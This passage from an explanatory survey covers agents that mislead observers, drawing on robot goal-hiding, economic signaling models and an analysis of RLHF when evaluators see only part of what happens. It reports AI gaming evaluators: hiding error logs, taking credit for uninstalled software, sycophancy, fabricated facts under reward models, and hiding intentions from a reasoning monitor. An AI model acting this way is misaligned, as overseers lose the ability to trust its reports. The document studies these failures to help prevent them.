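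An observer who has a copy of the planner can defeat the basic method by running it for each possible goal and checking which run matches what the robot did. Sreedharan and colleagues describe a remedy in which the planner picks one of the k goals at random and plans as if it were the real one. It then looks for a way to reach the real goal that would produce the same observations. If the goals are independent, even an observer who knows the procedure can identify the real goal with a probability of at most 1/k. With two goals, that limit is 1/2, as in the repeated game.

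A robot can also inform one observer while misleading another, if they see different things. In *Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously*, Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2019) give the example of a truck that must deliver two of four packages, which makes six possible pairs. Two of the packages are at factory A and two at factory B. A friendly observer can tell which factory each package came from, and an adversary cannot. If the truck takes one package from each factory, the friend can only narrow the six pairs to four. If it takes both from factory A, the friend knows exactly which pair it has, while the adversary still considers all six possible.

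A moving robot can hide its goal just by staying out of sight. In one of Yammanuru and colleagues' simulations, a straight path had a legibility score of 0.440 for a hostile observer, a decoy path scored 0.266, and a path that avoided the observer's view scored 0. The score of 0 exaggerates the benefit of hiding, because the calculation gives the true goal no probability when the observer has seen nothing. Such an observer is uninformed rather than deceived, and could still guess the goal correctly.

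### Misleading behavior that nobody asked for

The designers of all these systems asked for concealment, but Losey and Sadigh (2019), in *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust*, show how a robot can come to mislead a person when its reward doesn't include the person's beliefs.

In their example, a robot and a person set a table over two rounds. In each round, only one of them can bring plates, up to a maximum of two. At the end, each gets 1 point for every plate on the table, whoever brought it. Each also loses points for their own effort in each round, equal to c times the square of the number of plates they carried. The robot's c is 0.2 and the person's is 0.25. The robot knows both values, but the person knows only their own.

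If the person knew the robot's cost, the robot would bring two plates in each round. It would earn 4 − 0.2 × (4 + 4) = 2.4, and the person would earn 4 without doing anything.

Now suppose the person doesn't know the cost and considers every value from 0 to 1.5 equally likely. The robot can do better by bringing a single plate:

1. For an honest robot, carrying one plate in a round is worth 1 − c and carrying two is worth 2 − 4c. Two is better whenever c is below 1/3.
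2. A trusting person assumes that the robot behaves as it would if they already knew its cost. When it brings one plate, they conclude that c must lie between 1/3 and 1, and their average estimate becomes 2/3.
3. Such a robot would bring only one more plate. The person can bring two, which is worth 2 − 0.25 × 4 = 1 to them, as much as letting the robot bring one. In Losey and Sadigh's solution the person carries.
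4. The table ends up with three plates. The robot earns 3 − 0.2 = 2.8, and the person earns 3 − 1 = 2.

By carrying one plate instead of four, the robot has gained 0.4 points and cost the person 2.

Even a fully rational person, who realizes that the robot may be bluffing and works out when bluffing would benefit it, is misled. Bluffing earns the robot 3 − c and honesty earns it 4 − 8c, so it gains from bluffing whenever c is above 1/7. From a single plate, this person can therefore infer only that c lies between 1/7 and 1, for an average of 4/7. That is still well above 1/3, so they too bring two plates. Their choice is reasonable given what they know, because 7/9 of the values in that range are above 1/3, but this robot's c is 0.2.

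The result changes if the person starts out fairly sure that carrying takes the robot little effort. Losey and Sadigh use a prior that favors low values of c. If that prior is exponential with a mean of 0.1, which fits their figures, only about 15% of the probability between 1/7 and 1 lies above 1/3. A rational person now takes a single plate as a probable bluff and isn't persuaded, so the robot carries all four. A trusting person never considers a bluff, so they still conclude that c is above 1/3 and bring two plates, although their average estimate of c is now only 0.43.

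| Person | Prior belief about the robot's cost | Plates the robot brings | Plates the person brings | Robot's payoff | Person's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | All values equally likely | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Trusting | All values equally likely | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Rational | Low values more likely | 4 | 0 | 2.4 | 4 |
| Trusting | Low values more likely | 1 | 2 | 2.8 | 2 |

Only with the second prior does trust itself do the damage, and there it costs the person half their payoff.

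### The means and the motive

The robot can bluff because it models an uncertain person, and it has a reason to bluff because its objective differs from theirs. If it instead acts as if the person already knew its cost, it carries all four plates, even though its reward is just as selfish. It also carries all four if it keeps the observer model but is rewarded for the sum of both payoffs, because carrying them then earns it 6.4 and bluffing earns it 4.8. In RLHF, the corresponding difference in objectives is the gap between the approval proxy and the true return.

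A gap doesn't always leave the person worse off. In another of Losey and Sadigh's simulations, a robot and a person moved a table toward a target, and the robot began by pulling it the wrong way. This convinced the simulated person that the robot gave a lot of weight to saving its own effort, so they took over most of the work. Both did better by their own objectives than when the robot pushed toward the target from the start. The person had initially underestimated the weight the robot gave to effort about fiftyfold, so the pull at first moved their belief toward the truth. But when the simulated person did not learn from the robot's actions, the robot sometimes did worse than if it had never tried to influence them.

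Losey and Sadigh then tested a similar maneuver on ten volunteers, who balanced a simulated pole on a cart with a robot's help. One version of the robot always helped, and the other tipped the pole off balance at the start to get the person more involved. People worked more with the second version, but the pole stayed up for less of the time. The robot's goal was to keep the pole upright, but people were less inclined to think so with the second version (3.45 out of 7, against 5.60 with the first). Yet they felt they understood the two versions about equally well.

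The researchers scripted this maneuver, so the experiment shows that it can mislead people. The evidence that a robot would find it without being scripted comes from the calculations and simulations. The volunteers were also partly right, since the robot's objective included making them do more of the work. That could be a sensible objective in rehabilitation, where patients who get too much help stop making an effort.

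Shared objectives remove the motive to deceive only if the person would make good use of the truth. Sreedharan and colleagues discuss agents that lie for the benefit of a team, much as a doctor might prescribe a placebo. The agent might give a simple but false explanation because the true one would take too long to follow, or change a teammate's beliefs because it expects them to choose badly otherwise. In user studies, laypeople seemed open to such lies if they were guaranteed to help the team. An agent can rarely guarantee that, because its own information may be wrong, in which case it could talk a teammate out of a correct belief.

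## What happens when the observer knows the agent wants to impress

Many of the observers discussed so far took the agent's behavior at face value. People who know an agent wants to impress them may allow for it, as employers do when they read a job application. Economists have studied this situation for decades, usually by assuming that the observer reasons perfectly and knows the agent's goal. Such an observer is right on average, but the agent can still waste effort, sway decisions in its own favor, or withhold useful information.

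### Effort that fools nobody

In 1999 the economist Bengt Holmström published a model of "career concerns", in which a manager works hard because future employers will judge their ability by the results. Heinsalu (2018), in *Corrigendum to "Managerial Incentive Problems"*, corrected some errors in the model's mathematics and found that its results were qualitatively the same.

In a simple version, the observer sees one number, x, which adds up the agent's ability θ, the effort a that it puts into looking able, and luck ε:

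x = θ + a + ε.

Ability θ and luck each have mean 0 and variance 1, and nobody knows either in advance. The agent's net reward is the observer's estimate of θ minus a²/2, where a is the agent's effort.

1. The observer expects some amount of effort, a*, and subtracts it. If the guess is right, θ + ε remains.
2. Ability supplies half of the variance in that remainder, 1/(1 + 1), so the observer credits half of it to ability. The estimate is ½(x − a*).
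3. Ability and luck average 0, so the agent can expect ½(a − a*) − a²/2. A little more effort earns 1/2 per unit and costs a per unit, so the agent stops at a = 1/2, which costs it 1/8.
4. The observer can do the same calculation and sets a* to 1/2. The estimate becomes ½(θ + ε), exactly what it would have been if the agent had made no effort and the observer had expected none.

The effort doesn't fool the observer, and it leaves the agent 1/8 worse off. The agent can't just stop, because the observer would still subtract 1/2 and mistake the missing effort for low ability.

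| Effort the observer subtracts | Effort the agent makes | Average estimate of ability | Agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/8 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

The agent's best effort in step 3 does not depend on a*, so the agent works just as hard to impress a suspicious observer as a naive one, although the suspicious observer ends up with a more accurate belief. The wasted effort increases when the observer can see ability more clearly. If luck played no part, the observer would credit the whole remainder to ability, and the agent would raise its effort to 1, at a cost of 1/2. The effort disappears only if the observer already knows the agent's ability.

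Whether this effort is wasted depends on what it produces. The managers in Holmström's model do real work, and an employer may be glad that reputation makes them do it, but a robot that waves its arm to look busy produces nothing.

Economists call this kind of interference signal jamming. In Fudenberg and Tirole's *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation* (1986), a new company uses its current profit to judge whether it can survive in a market, and an established rival preys on it to interfere with that judgment. The newcomer already knows everything about the rival and is trying to learn about itself.

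The subtraction also requires the observer to know how much effort to expect from each agent. Suppose half the agents can't make any effort to impress, and the observer can't tell which ones. The observer then subtracts about 1/4 from everybody, and so rates the agents that try to impress about 1/8 too high and the others about 1/8 too low. The average rating is still correct, but an employer who hires the top-rated agents will hire too many of those that try to impress.

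### Persuading a judge who knows what the prosecutor wants

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether one person can change a rational person's decision just by choosing what information that person gets. Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor decides which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the full result honestly. The judge knows all this, wants the correct verdict, and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty.

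Without an investigation the judge would acquit everyone, and after a perfect one the judge would convict 30%. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants:

- The investigation points to guilt for all 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge sees a 50% chance of guilt and convicts all 60.
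- It clears the other 40, and the judge acquits them.

The judge convicts 60 of every 100 defendants while knowing that 70 are innocent. The judge's beliefs are all accurate, including the belief that each convicted defendant has a 50% chance of being guilty. Yet the judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases, the same number as by acquitting everyone without an investigation, so only the prosecutor benefits from it.

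The prosecutor can't raise the conviction rate above 60%. A rational observer's beliefs, averaged over everything they might be shown, must equal the belief they started with. Here the average is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Each conviction requires a belief of at least 0.5, so a conviction rate of p contributes at least 0.5p to the average. Since the average is 0.3, p cannot exceed 0.6. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that this averaging rule is the only limit rationality imposes. They also showed that a sender who can't commit to honest reporting never gains more than one who can, so the prosecutor could not exceed 60% by lying.

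An agent therefore can't keep a rational observer too optimistic on average, provided the observer's starting belief was right. Bias lasts only if the observer misjudges the source. If the judge wrongly thought that the investigation never pointed to an innocent person, the prosecutor could have it point to all 100 defendants and get them all convicted. In a survey of this research, Kamenica (2019) states explicitly that the theory assumes people understand how the information was produced and respond to it rationally.

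The rule permits mistakes in particular cases. In the plate game, for instance, the rational person correctly allowed for bluffing but was still wrong about the robot in front of them.

In the robot hand example, the rater who was 90% sure of seeing a grasp relied on a belief that stopped being accurate once the robot learned to hover. A rater who knew about the hovering would give no credit for the image, or for a real grasp that looked the same, so the robot would have no reason to learn to grasp.

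### Agreeing with the boss

Discounting is harder when the agent knows what the observer already thinks. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) showed that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on the supervisor's subjective evaluation. Suppose a boss wants to know the best value for some design setting, and a worker can research it. The boss has only a rough estimate to check the worker's report against, so they pay more the closer the report comes to that estimate. This encourages careful research as long as the worker doesn't know what the boss thinks. A worker who gets a hint of the boss's estimate earns more by reporting what the boss expects to hear.

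Some invented numbers show how much this can distort a report. The worker's research gives a value of 10, with an error variance of 1. The boss's estimate has an error variance of 2. The worker has overheard a remark suggesting that the boss's estimate is about 20, and the remark reflects that estimate with an error variance of 1.

An honest worker would give the remark some weight, because the boss also knows something about the right setting. The remark's error variance as evidence about that setting is 2 + 1 = 3, so it gets a weight of 1/4 and the honest answer is 12.5. To predict the boss's estimate, the worker should instead give the remark a weight of 3/4, because the error variance is then 1 for the remark and 1 + 2 = 3 for the research. If pay falls with the square of the gap between the report and the boss's estimate, the worker reports 17.5.

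Suppose the boss knows that the worker is a yes-man and knows the exact formula for the report, which is a quarter of the research result plus three quarters of the remark. The boss still can't recover the research result. Multiplying the report by 4 and subtracting three times the boss's own estimate leaves the research result plus three times the error in the remark. The error variance is then 1 + 9 × 1 = 10, ten times that of the research alone.

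Prendergast concluded that firms may do better without incentive pay. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, writes that if pay doesn't depend on the report, workers are fully honest but make as little effort as they can. But Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that an optimally designed contract can get both hard work and a truthful report.

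Bosses can also hide their opinions. According to Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about Prendergast's paper, the model implies that they should do so until the last possible moment, but real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. One explanation in the post is that those bosses have bosses too, who judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. People who include their own opinion in a question to a language model also reveal it too early, often without any such reason.

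### When watching the work makes it worse

Watching the agent more closely can do harm, though it seems a reasonable response. Prat distinguishes between seeing the results of an agent's action and seeing the action itself, and shows that the harm can come from seeing the action.

His example can be recast with an inspector who must say whether a machine is faulty. Half of all machines are faulty, and half of all inspectors are good. A good inspector always detects a fault, but on a sound machine their finding is no better than a coin flip. The other inspectors' findings are no better than a coin flip on any machine. Inspectors don't know which kind they are, and they want their employer to think they are good.

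First suppose that the employer learns only whether the verdict turned out to be right. The inspector's best policy is to report what they found. Good inspectors are then right 3/4 of the time and the others 1/2, for an average of 5/8. A correct verdict raises the employer's belief that the inspector is good from 1/2 to 3/5, and a wrong one lowers it to 1/3. (Prat gives 2/5 for a wrong verdict, but the beliefs would then not average to 1/2. The slip doesn't affect his argument.)

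Now let the employer see the verdict as well. If inspectors went on reporting honestly, the employer would believe the following:

| Verdict | Chance the inspector is good, if the machine was faulty | Chance the inspector is good, if the machine was sound |
|---|---|---|
| "Faulty" | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "Sound" | 0 | 1/2 |

A good inspector is more likely to say "faulty", so saying it never looks worse than saying "sound" and sometimes looks better. An inspector who has found nothing wrong will therefore say "faulty" anyway. The employer understands this and learns nothing from the verdicts, which are now right only half the time. By watching more closely, the employer gets worse decisions and can no longer tell good inspectors from bad ones.

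The harm arises when one answer makes the agent look much more able than the other. But if good inspectors also recognized sound machines at least 75% of the time, inspectors would still report honestly, and seeing their verdicts would help the employer judge the inspectors.

Prat also found that only the fear of visible failure deters this conformity. The more likely the results are to become known, the more freely an employer can watch the actions too. He notes that more than thirty countries have open-government codes, and that all of them allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. He also mentions evidence that American pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did, even though pension investors follow their managers' strategies more closely. That fits his theory, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

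### Which assumptions hold for AI systems

These models describe agents that plan how to look good, but training can produce the same behavior without any planning, as it did with the robot hand. The commitment assumption also carries over fairly well. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor must choose an investigation before knowing its result. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, argue that AI companies are in a similar position, because they can determine during training how a model turns what it learns into an answer but can't weigh each question as it arrives.

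In one model, a company advertises how reliable its assistant is, and a user asks about a subject on which it may be less reliable. The user is rational and knows how a weaker assistant would answer, but not whether this one is weaker. The company wants the user to believe the assistant is as reliable as advertised. A reliable assistant has good evidence, so its answers are often far from what the user expected, while a weaker assistant's answers should stay closer. Answers far from the user's expectations therefore make an assistant look reliable, so the weaker assistant exaggerates.

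Cheng and Reshidi illustrate this with an advertised assistant that gives its evidence a weight of 0.97 against the user's starting belief, and a weaker one that gives it 0.3. Suppose the user expects the answer to be 100, and the weaker assistant's honest estimate is 103. Under their formula, it reports 105.4 if the user never checks, 103.6 if the user checks a quarter of answers, and 103.2 if the user checks every one.

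The result changes if users mostly check answers that surprise them. The weaker assistant then gains by staying close to what they already believe, because those answers are checked less often. In one example, the chance of a check rises from zero for an expected answer to a quarter for a very surprising one, and the assistant shifts about 85% of its answers toward the user's view. This is a form of sycophancy, although nothing in the model rewards agreement. Cheng and Reshidi prove that no pattern of checking makes truthful answers the company's best policy. The distortion never changes the order of the answers, so users could undo it if they knew which assistant they had, but they don't know this.

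The direction of the distortion depends on the kind of question. Cheng and Reshidi contrast their result with a 2006 model by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, in which a source can give only one of two answers. A poorly informed source contradicts the more likely answer more often than a perfectly informed one would, so a source looks better informed by giving that answer.

The theory assumes that the observer knows the agent's policy. Of its assumptions, this one fits AI least well, because companies don't publish a formula for how their models shade answers. The theory also needs a list of the things that might be true, with a probability for each. A commenter on Tadepalli's *Bayesian persuasion*, a post that applies the theory to persuasive AI, expected such a list to be practically impossible to draw up in most cases.

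During RLHF, the observer that gives the reward is usually a reward model. A fixed reward model never discounts, just like the observer in the first row of the signal-jamming table, who always subtracts 0. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against reward models of similar size and measured quality with two larger reward models. Between 41% and 66% of the gain in reward had no matching gain in quality.

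The models learned to produce whatever their reward model scored too highly. One reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, and language models trained on it made up facts about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, compared with 83% to 95% before this training. Another gave higher scores to displays of diligence. The two kinds of language model trained on it left 67% and 98% of simple factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look up the answer instead.

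In this experiment, the closest thing to Holmström's cost of effort was a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Wang and colleagues think this penalty explains why quality leveled off instead of collapsing. Developers can also collect new judgments and retrain the reward model, which amounts to discounting with a delay. Earlier work that Wang and colleagues cite found that repeating this reduces the problem, though each round helps less than the one before.

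Prat's agents work for their reputation because they can't sign long-term contracts that tie their pay to results. But AI developers write the reward themselves, so they can read a model's reasoning without rewarding the model for how that reasoning looks, which is roughly what the employer in Prat's paper would like to promise. This matters because Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and others in which training a model against a monitor of its written reasoning taught it to hide its intentions.

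Some evidence suggests that human observers don't fully discount flattery. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed real conflicts in their lives with an AI. Sycophantic answers left them more convinced that they were right and more eager to keep using the model. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by Conlon and Schwardmann, reports a different result from 1,500 participants facing a range of decisions. The advice measurably favored the choices participants already leaned toward, yet on average it moved their choices the other way, which the vast majority of experts surveyed for the study had not expected. Participants may have discounted the flattery, or the advice may have contained enough new arguments to change their minds despite it.

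## Learning from feedback when the evaluator sees only part of what happened

People who rate AI agents often see only part of the agents' work. A ChatGPT user can give an answer a thumbs-up without having seen the web pages behind it, and a software assistant may do most of its work in the background. Lang and colleagues worked out what RLHF teaches an agent when the evaluator, the person whose judgments train it, sees only part of what happened. The agent learns to do whatever looks best to the evaluator. If that differs from what is best, the agent will lead the evaluator to overrate its work more than an agent that did what is best would, or it will give up some of the work's value so that the evaluator underrates it less, or both.

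### How RLHF comes to reward appearances

Apart from what the evaluator can see, the model follows standard RLHF:

1. As the agent works, its environment passes through a series of states, which make up the history s. The true return G(s) adds up the rewards of those states.
2. The evaluator sees only an observation o, such as a log file. A given history always produces the same observation, but different histories can produce identical ones.
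3. The evaluator knows that their view is incomplete. They value the observation at G_obs, the average return under their belief B(s | o).
4. When they compare two observations, they follow the choice rule given earlier, with G_obs as the total that counts.
5. The learning algorithm fits a reward model to these choices as if the evaluator had seen the full histories.

Step 5 causes the problem. Under the choice rule, the log odds that the evaluator prefers one history to another equal the difference between the two histories' values of G_obs. With enough comparisons, the algorithm can therefore work out G_obs for every history, up to a constant that doesn't affect which behavior scores best. It then treats G_obs as if it were G. J(π) is the average of G over the histories that a policy π produces, and J_obs(π) is the average of G_obs over the same histories. The person wants the policy with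 the highest J, but the algorithm searches for the one with the highest J_obs.

Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions generous, because real people choose less consistently than the rule implies. The same problem affects direct preference optimization, a popular method that trains a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model.

### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

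An evaluator can be wrong about a history in two directions:

E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)), the overestimation error

E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)), the underestimation error

Averaging these over the histories a policy produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π). Lang and colleagues compare each policy with a reference policy, usually the truly best one. A policy shows deceptive inflation if both its Ē⁺ and its J_obs are higher than the reference policy's, meaning that the evaluator overestimates it more and approves of it more. It shows overjustification if both its Ē⁻ and its J are lower than the reference policy's, meaning that the evaluator underestimates it less but gets worse results.

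Correcting an evaluator's underestimate is usually good, but an agent overjustifies when it sacrifices too much to do so. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets their advisor for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes and spend the rest of the hour planning. If the student spends the whole hour explaining, the advisor learns more about that work, but they have no time left to plan.

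The central theorem concerns a policy π_obs that looks best but isn't best, and a policy π* that is best but doesn't look best. Relative to π*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof is short:

1. On any history, at least one of the two errors is zero, and the other is the size of the gap between G_obs and G. Averaging gives J_obs(π) − J(π) = Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) for every policy.
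2. Compared with π*, π_obs has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left-hand side is larger for π_obs. The right-hand side must be larger too, which means that Ē⁺ is higher, or Ē⁻ is lower, or both.
3. If Ē⁺ is higher, this is deceptive inflation, because J_obs is also higher. If Ē⁻ is lower, it is overjustification, because J is also lower.

The argument applies to any policy change that looks like an improvement but makes the policy worse, even if neither policy is optimal. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies the evaluation error required. For a worse policy to look at least as good as the best one, the error must favor it more than it favors the best policy, by at least the true return the worse policy gives up.

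Lang and colleagues use "deceptive" without implying intent, and they defend the word because the evaluator ends up with a false belief either way. Overestimation isn't a failure in itself, since the evaluator may overrate even the best available policy.

When answers are either right or wrong, the two errors are wrong answers the evaluator accepts and right answers they reject. If training raises approval but the share of right answers stays the same, evaluators must be accepting more of the wrong answers, rejecting fewer of the right ones, or both, a prediction that experiments can check.

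### Hiding an error message

In the first worked example, an assistant installs Nvidia's graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, software that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. Installing the drivers earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns 10, while a failed attempt at CUDA loses 5. The assistant can discard any error messages by adding a short instruction to its command. The person dislikes hidden failures, so hiding one subtracts a further r points.

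The evaluator sees only the log. If it reports the drivers and contains nothing about CUDA, either the assistant stopped after the drivers or it tried CUDA, failed and hid the error. Call the probability that the evaluator gives to a hidden failure their suspicion, h. A silent log then looks as if it is worth

(1 − h) × 1 + h × (1 − 5 − r) = 1 − h(5 + r).

A failure that appears in the log is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the evaluator values it correctly. Successful installations look the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so only failures matter to the comparison. Hiding them looks better when 1 − h(5 + r) is greater than −4, which means when

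h < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 1, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors unless the evaluator's suspicion is above 5/6 (about 83%). With r = 5, the threshold drops to 50%. Lang and colleagues trained policies with a simulated evaluator at many values of h and r, and the behavior switched exactly where the formula predicts.

The table uses r = 1 and assumes that the drivers are already in place.

| What the assistant does next | True return, 50% chance of success | How it looks at 50% suspicion | True return, 10% chance of success | How it looks at 90% suspicion |
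|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the installation has a 50% chance of success, the assistant should try it and log any errors, but hiding the errors looks one point better to the evaluator. Hiding them is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5.

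A more suspicious evaluator would fix this case but cause a different failure when the installation will probably not work. With a 10% chance of success, the assistant should stop after installing the drivers. But a very suspicious evaluator takes the silent log as a sign of a hidden failure, so the assistant learns to attempt the installation anyway and log the failure to prove that it has hidden nothing. This overjustification loses the person 3.5 points.

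However suspicious the evaluator is of a silent log, trying to install CUDA and hiding any errors looks better than stopping. Stopping always produces a silent log, while hiding errors produces one only when the installation fails, and otherwise the evaluator sees a success. RLHF therefore can never pick the right policy when the installation's chance of success is above zero but below one third.

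### Flooding the log with detail

In the second example, the assistant has installed Python and may also install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the installer logs only errors, so a successful installation produces no message. A "verbose" setting also logs successes, but the output is so long that the person would rather not see it.

Counting from the point where Python is in place, a quiet success is worth 5, a failure costs 1, and a verbose success is worth 5 − r. If the log contains nothing about NumPy, the evaluator believes with probability d that the assistant installed it. Let p be the chance that an attempt succeeds. The options then look as follows:

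- Stopping leaves a silent log, which looks worth 5d.
- Installing verbosely hides nothing, so it looks worth exactly what it is: p(5 − r) − (1 − p), or p(6 − r) − 1.
- Installing quietly looks worth 5d if it succeeds and −1 if it fails.

Installing quietly can never look best, because at its most successful it looks the same as stopping, and it also risks a visible failure. The choice is between the other two, and stopping looks better when

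d > (p(6 − r) − 1) / 5.

With p = 0.5 and r = 1, the threshold is 0.3.

| What the assistant does next | True return | How it looks if d = 0.9 | How it looks if d = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs quietly | 2 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

A trusting evaluator teaches the assistant to do nothing and take credit for an installation that never happened, while a distrustful one teaches it to log verbosely, at a penalty of half a point. In simulation, the formula again predicted the behavior well, with four exceptions in which the assistant logged verbosely when the formula predicted it would stop.

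The two failures can also occur together. With d = 0.9, stopping counts as deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates it by 4.5. It also meets the definition of overjustification, because the evaluator slightly underestimates the best policy but doesn't underestimate anything when the assistant stops.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

In both examples, the evaluator interprets a silent log the same way whatever the assistant has learned to do. Suppose instead that the evaluator knows the assistant's policy. If they know that it always tries CUDA and hides errors, they can be sure that a silent log means CUDA failed. With a 50% chance of success and r = 1, they then value hiding errors at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3, its true return. If they know that the assistant always stops after the drivers, they value the same silent log at 1, which is also correct.

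Lang and colleagues prove that J_obs equals J for every policy if the evaluator knows the policy and the environment exactly and updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule. The proof uses the averaging rule that limited Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, so errors in individual verdicts cancel out. This evaluator also learns of every change in the policy, which prevents the wasted effort that arises when an observer has to guess how hard an agent is trying.

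An evaluator like this could grade the policy without looking at the log, by calculating what the policy will achieve on average. Nobody can do that for a large neural network, whose behavior also changes throughout training. A standard reward model would lose the information about the policy anyway, because it gives a history the same score whichever policy produced it.

### Modeling what the evaluator cannot see

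A more practical fix is to correct the algorithm's assumption about the evaluator without changing the evaluator. If the algorithm is given B, it can treat each judgment as being about what the evaluator believed had happened, then search for values G that would explain all the judgments.

Lang and colleagues tested this on the two installation tasks with r = 1. They gave the algorithm a simulated evaluator's exact choice probabilities for 28 pairs of histories, along with the evaluator's exact beliefs.

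| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief | Standard RLHF | RLHF with the belief model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% suspicion | Tries CUDA and logs errors | Stops (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% trust | Stops | Installs quietly (best) |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% trust | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly (best) |

Standard RLHF failed in all four cases, and the corrected version found the best policy in three. The paper attributes the CUDA success to luck, because the feedback in that task doesn't contain enough information to guarantee it.

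### Different values, identical feedback

The missing information concerns successful installations, where the log looks the same whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. The evaluator can therefore only judge the two cases together. If they think both equally likely, their feedback gives only the average value, which is 10. Both are in fact worth 10, but the feedback would be the same if a success were worth 0 with error messages left on and 20 with them switched off. An algorithm that infers the second pair of values will teach the assistant to hide errors, even though its model of the evaluator is perfect.

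Lang and colleagues call this leftover freedom the ambiguity. Write B for the matrix of the evaluator's beliefs, which turns the values of histories into the values of observations, and Γ for the matrix that adds up the rewards of states to give the values of histories. The ambiguity is

ker B ∩ im Γ.

The first part, ker B, contains every change to the values that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. The second, im Γ, contains every change that some set of rewards for individual states could produce. By the theorem, another set of values fits the feedback if and only if it differs from the true one by a member of ker B ∩ im Γ, plus a constant. More comparisons of the same kind cannot rule out any of these alternatives.

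The NumPy task has no ambiguity, although its evaluator can't tell a quiet success from no attempt. The algorithm can fill the gap by subtraction:

1. The evaluator sees what happens when NumPy fails without Python, and when nothing is attempted. Comparing the two shows that a failure costs 1.
2. They also see NumPy fail after Python succeeds. Adding back the cost of the failure gives the value of Python alone.
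3. A silent log after Python looks better than Python alone by 5d. With d = 0.1, the difference is 0.5, and dividing by 0.1 gives the value of a quiet success, 5.

The last step depends on knowing d. Lang and colleagues prove that, when there is no ambiguity, sufficiently small errors in the belief model cause only small errors in the inferred values. How small the belief errors must be depends on the task. If the algorithm assumed d = 0.2 when the evaluator's real trust was 0.1, it would value a quiet success at 2.5. A verbose success, which it can still correctly value at 4, would then seem better, so the assistant would go back to flooding the log.

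A learner that ignores the ambiguity can do worse than standard RLHF. Suppose actions a and b are both worth 0 and look identical, while action c is worth 1 and is easy to recognize. Standard RLHF values all three correctly and picks c. If the evaluator thinks a and b are equally likely, values of 10 for a and −10 for b fit the feedback just as well, and an algorithm that chose those values would pick a. Lang and colleagues therefore suggest looking for algorithms that act cautiously when several sets of values fit the feedback.

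Uncertainty alone doesn't create this problem. In another of their examples, the evaluator is never more than two-thirds sure which of two actions the agent took, yet the feedback is enough to work out how much better one is than the other. The evaluator's beliefs change with what they see, so the feedback reflects two different mixtures of the same two unknowns, which is enough to separate them. The feedback is insufficient when it only ever reflects one mixture, as with the two kinds of CUDA success.

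### Objections and later work

A commenter on a post about the paper by Lang and colleagues called the central difficulty trivial. The commenter argued that no reward based on appearance can make an agent prefer the better of two outcomes that look the same, and that this has nothing to do with how people make choices. Lang largely agreed that the choice rule serves only to extract values from preferences. One of the paper's examples supports the commenter. Two actions usually lead to outcomes that look identical, but the better action carries a small risk of a third, visibly different outcome. RLHF never selects the better action, no matter how the evaluator votes. The theorem adds a description of what the resulting behavior must look like.

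A more practical objection is that nobody could write down the belief matrix, because people don't assign probabilities to every sequence of states a computer might pass through. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, accept this and assume that people think in features, such as "the hand grasped the ball". The evaluator judges an observation by how strongly they believe each feature is present. This model also covers evaluators who see everything but can't assess it, such as someone who reads an entire mathematical proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

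The robot hand shows how this could work. The rater thought a grasp was 90% likely in the original image and 5% likely in the one with white lines. If a grasp is worth x and hovering is worth y, the rater values the original image at 0.9x + 0.1y and the later one at 0.05x + 0.95y, a difference of 0.85(x − y). So if the rater values the first image 0.85 points above the second, a grasp must be worth 1 point more to them than hovering, even though neither image made them certain which had happened. Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible behavior can be built up, by adding and subtracting, from the features that evaluators believe they see.

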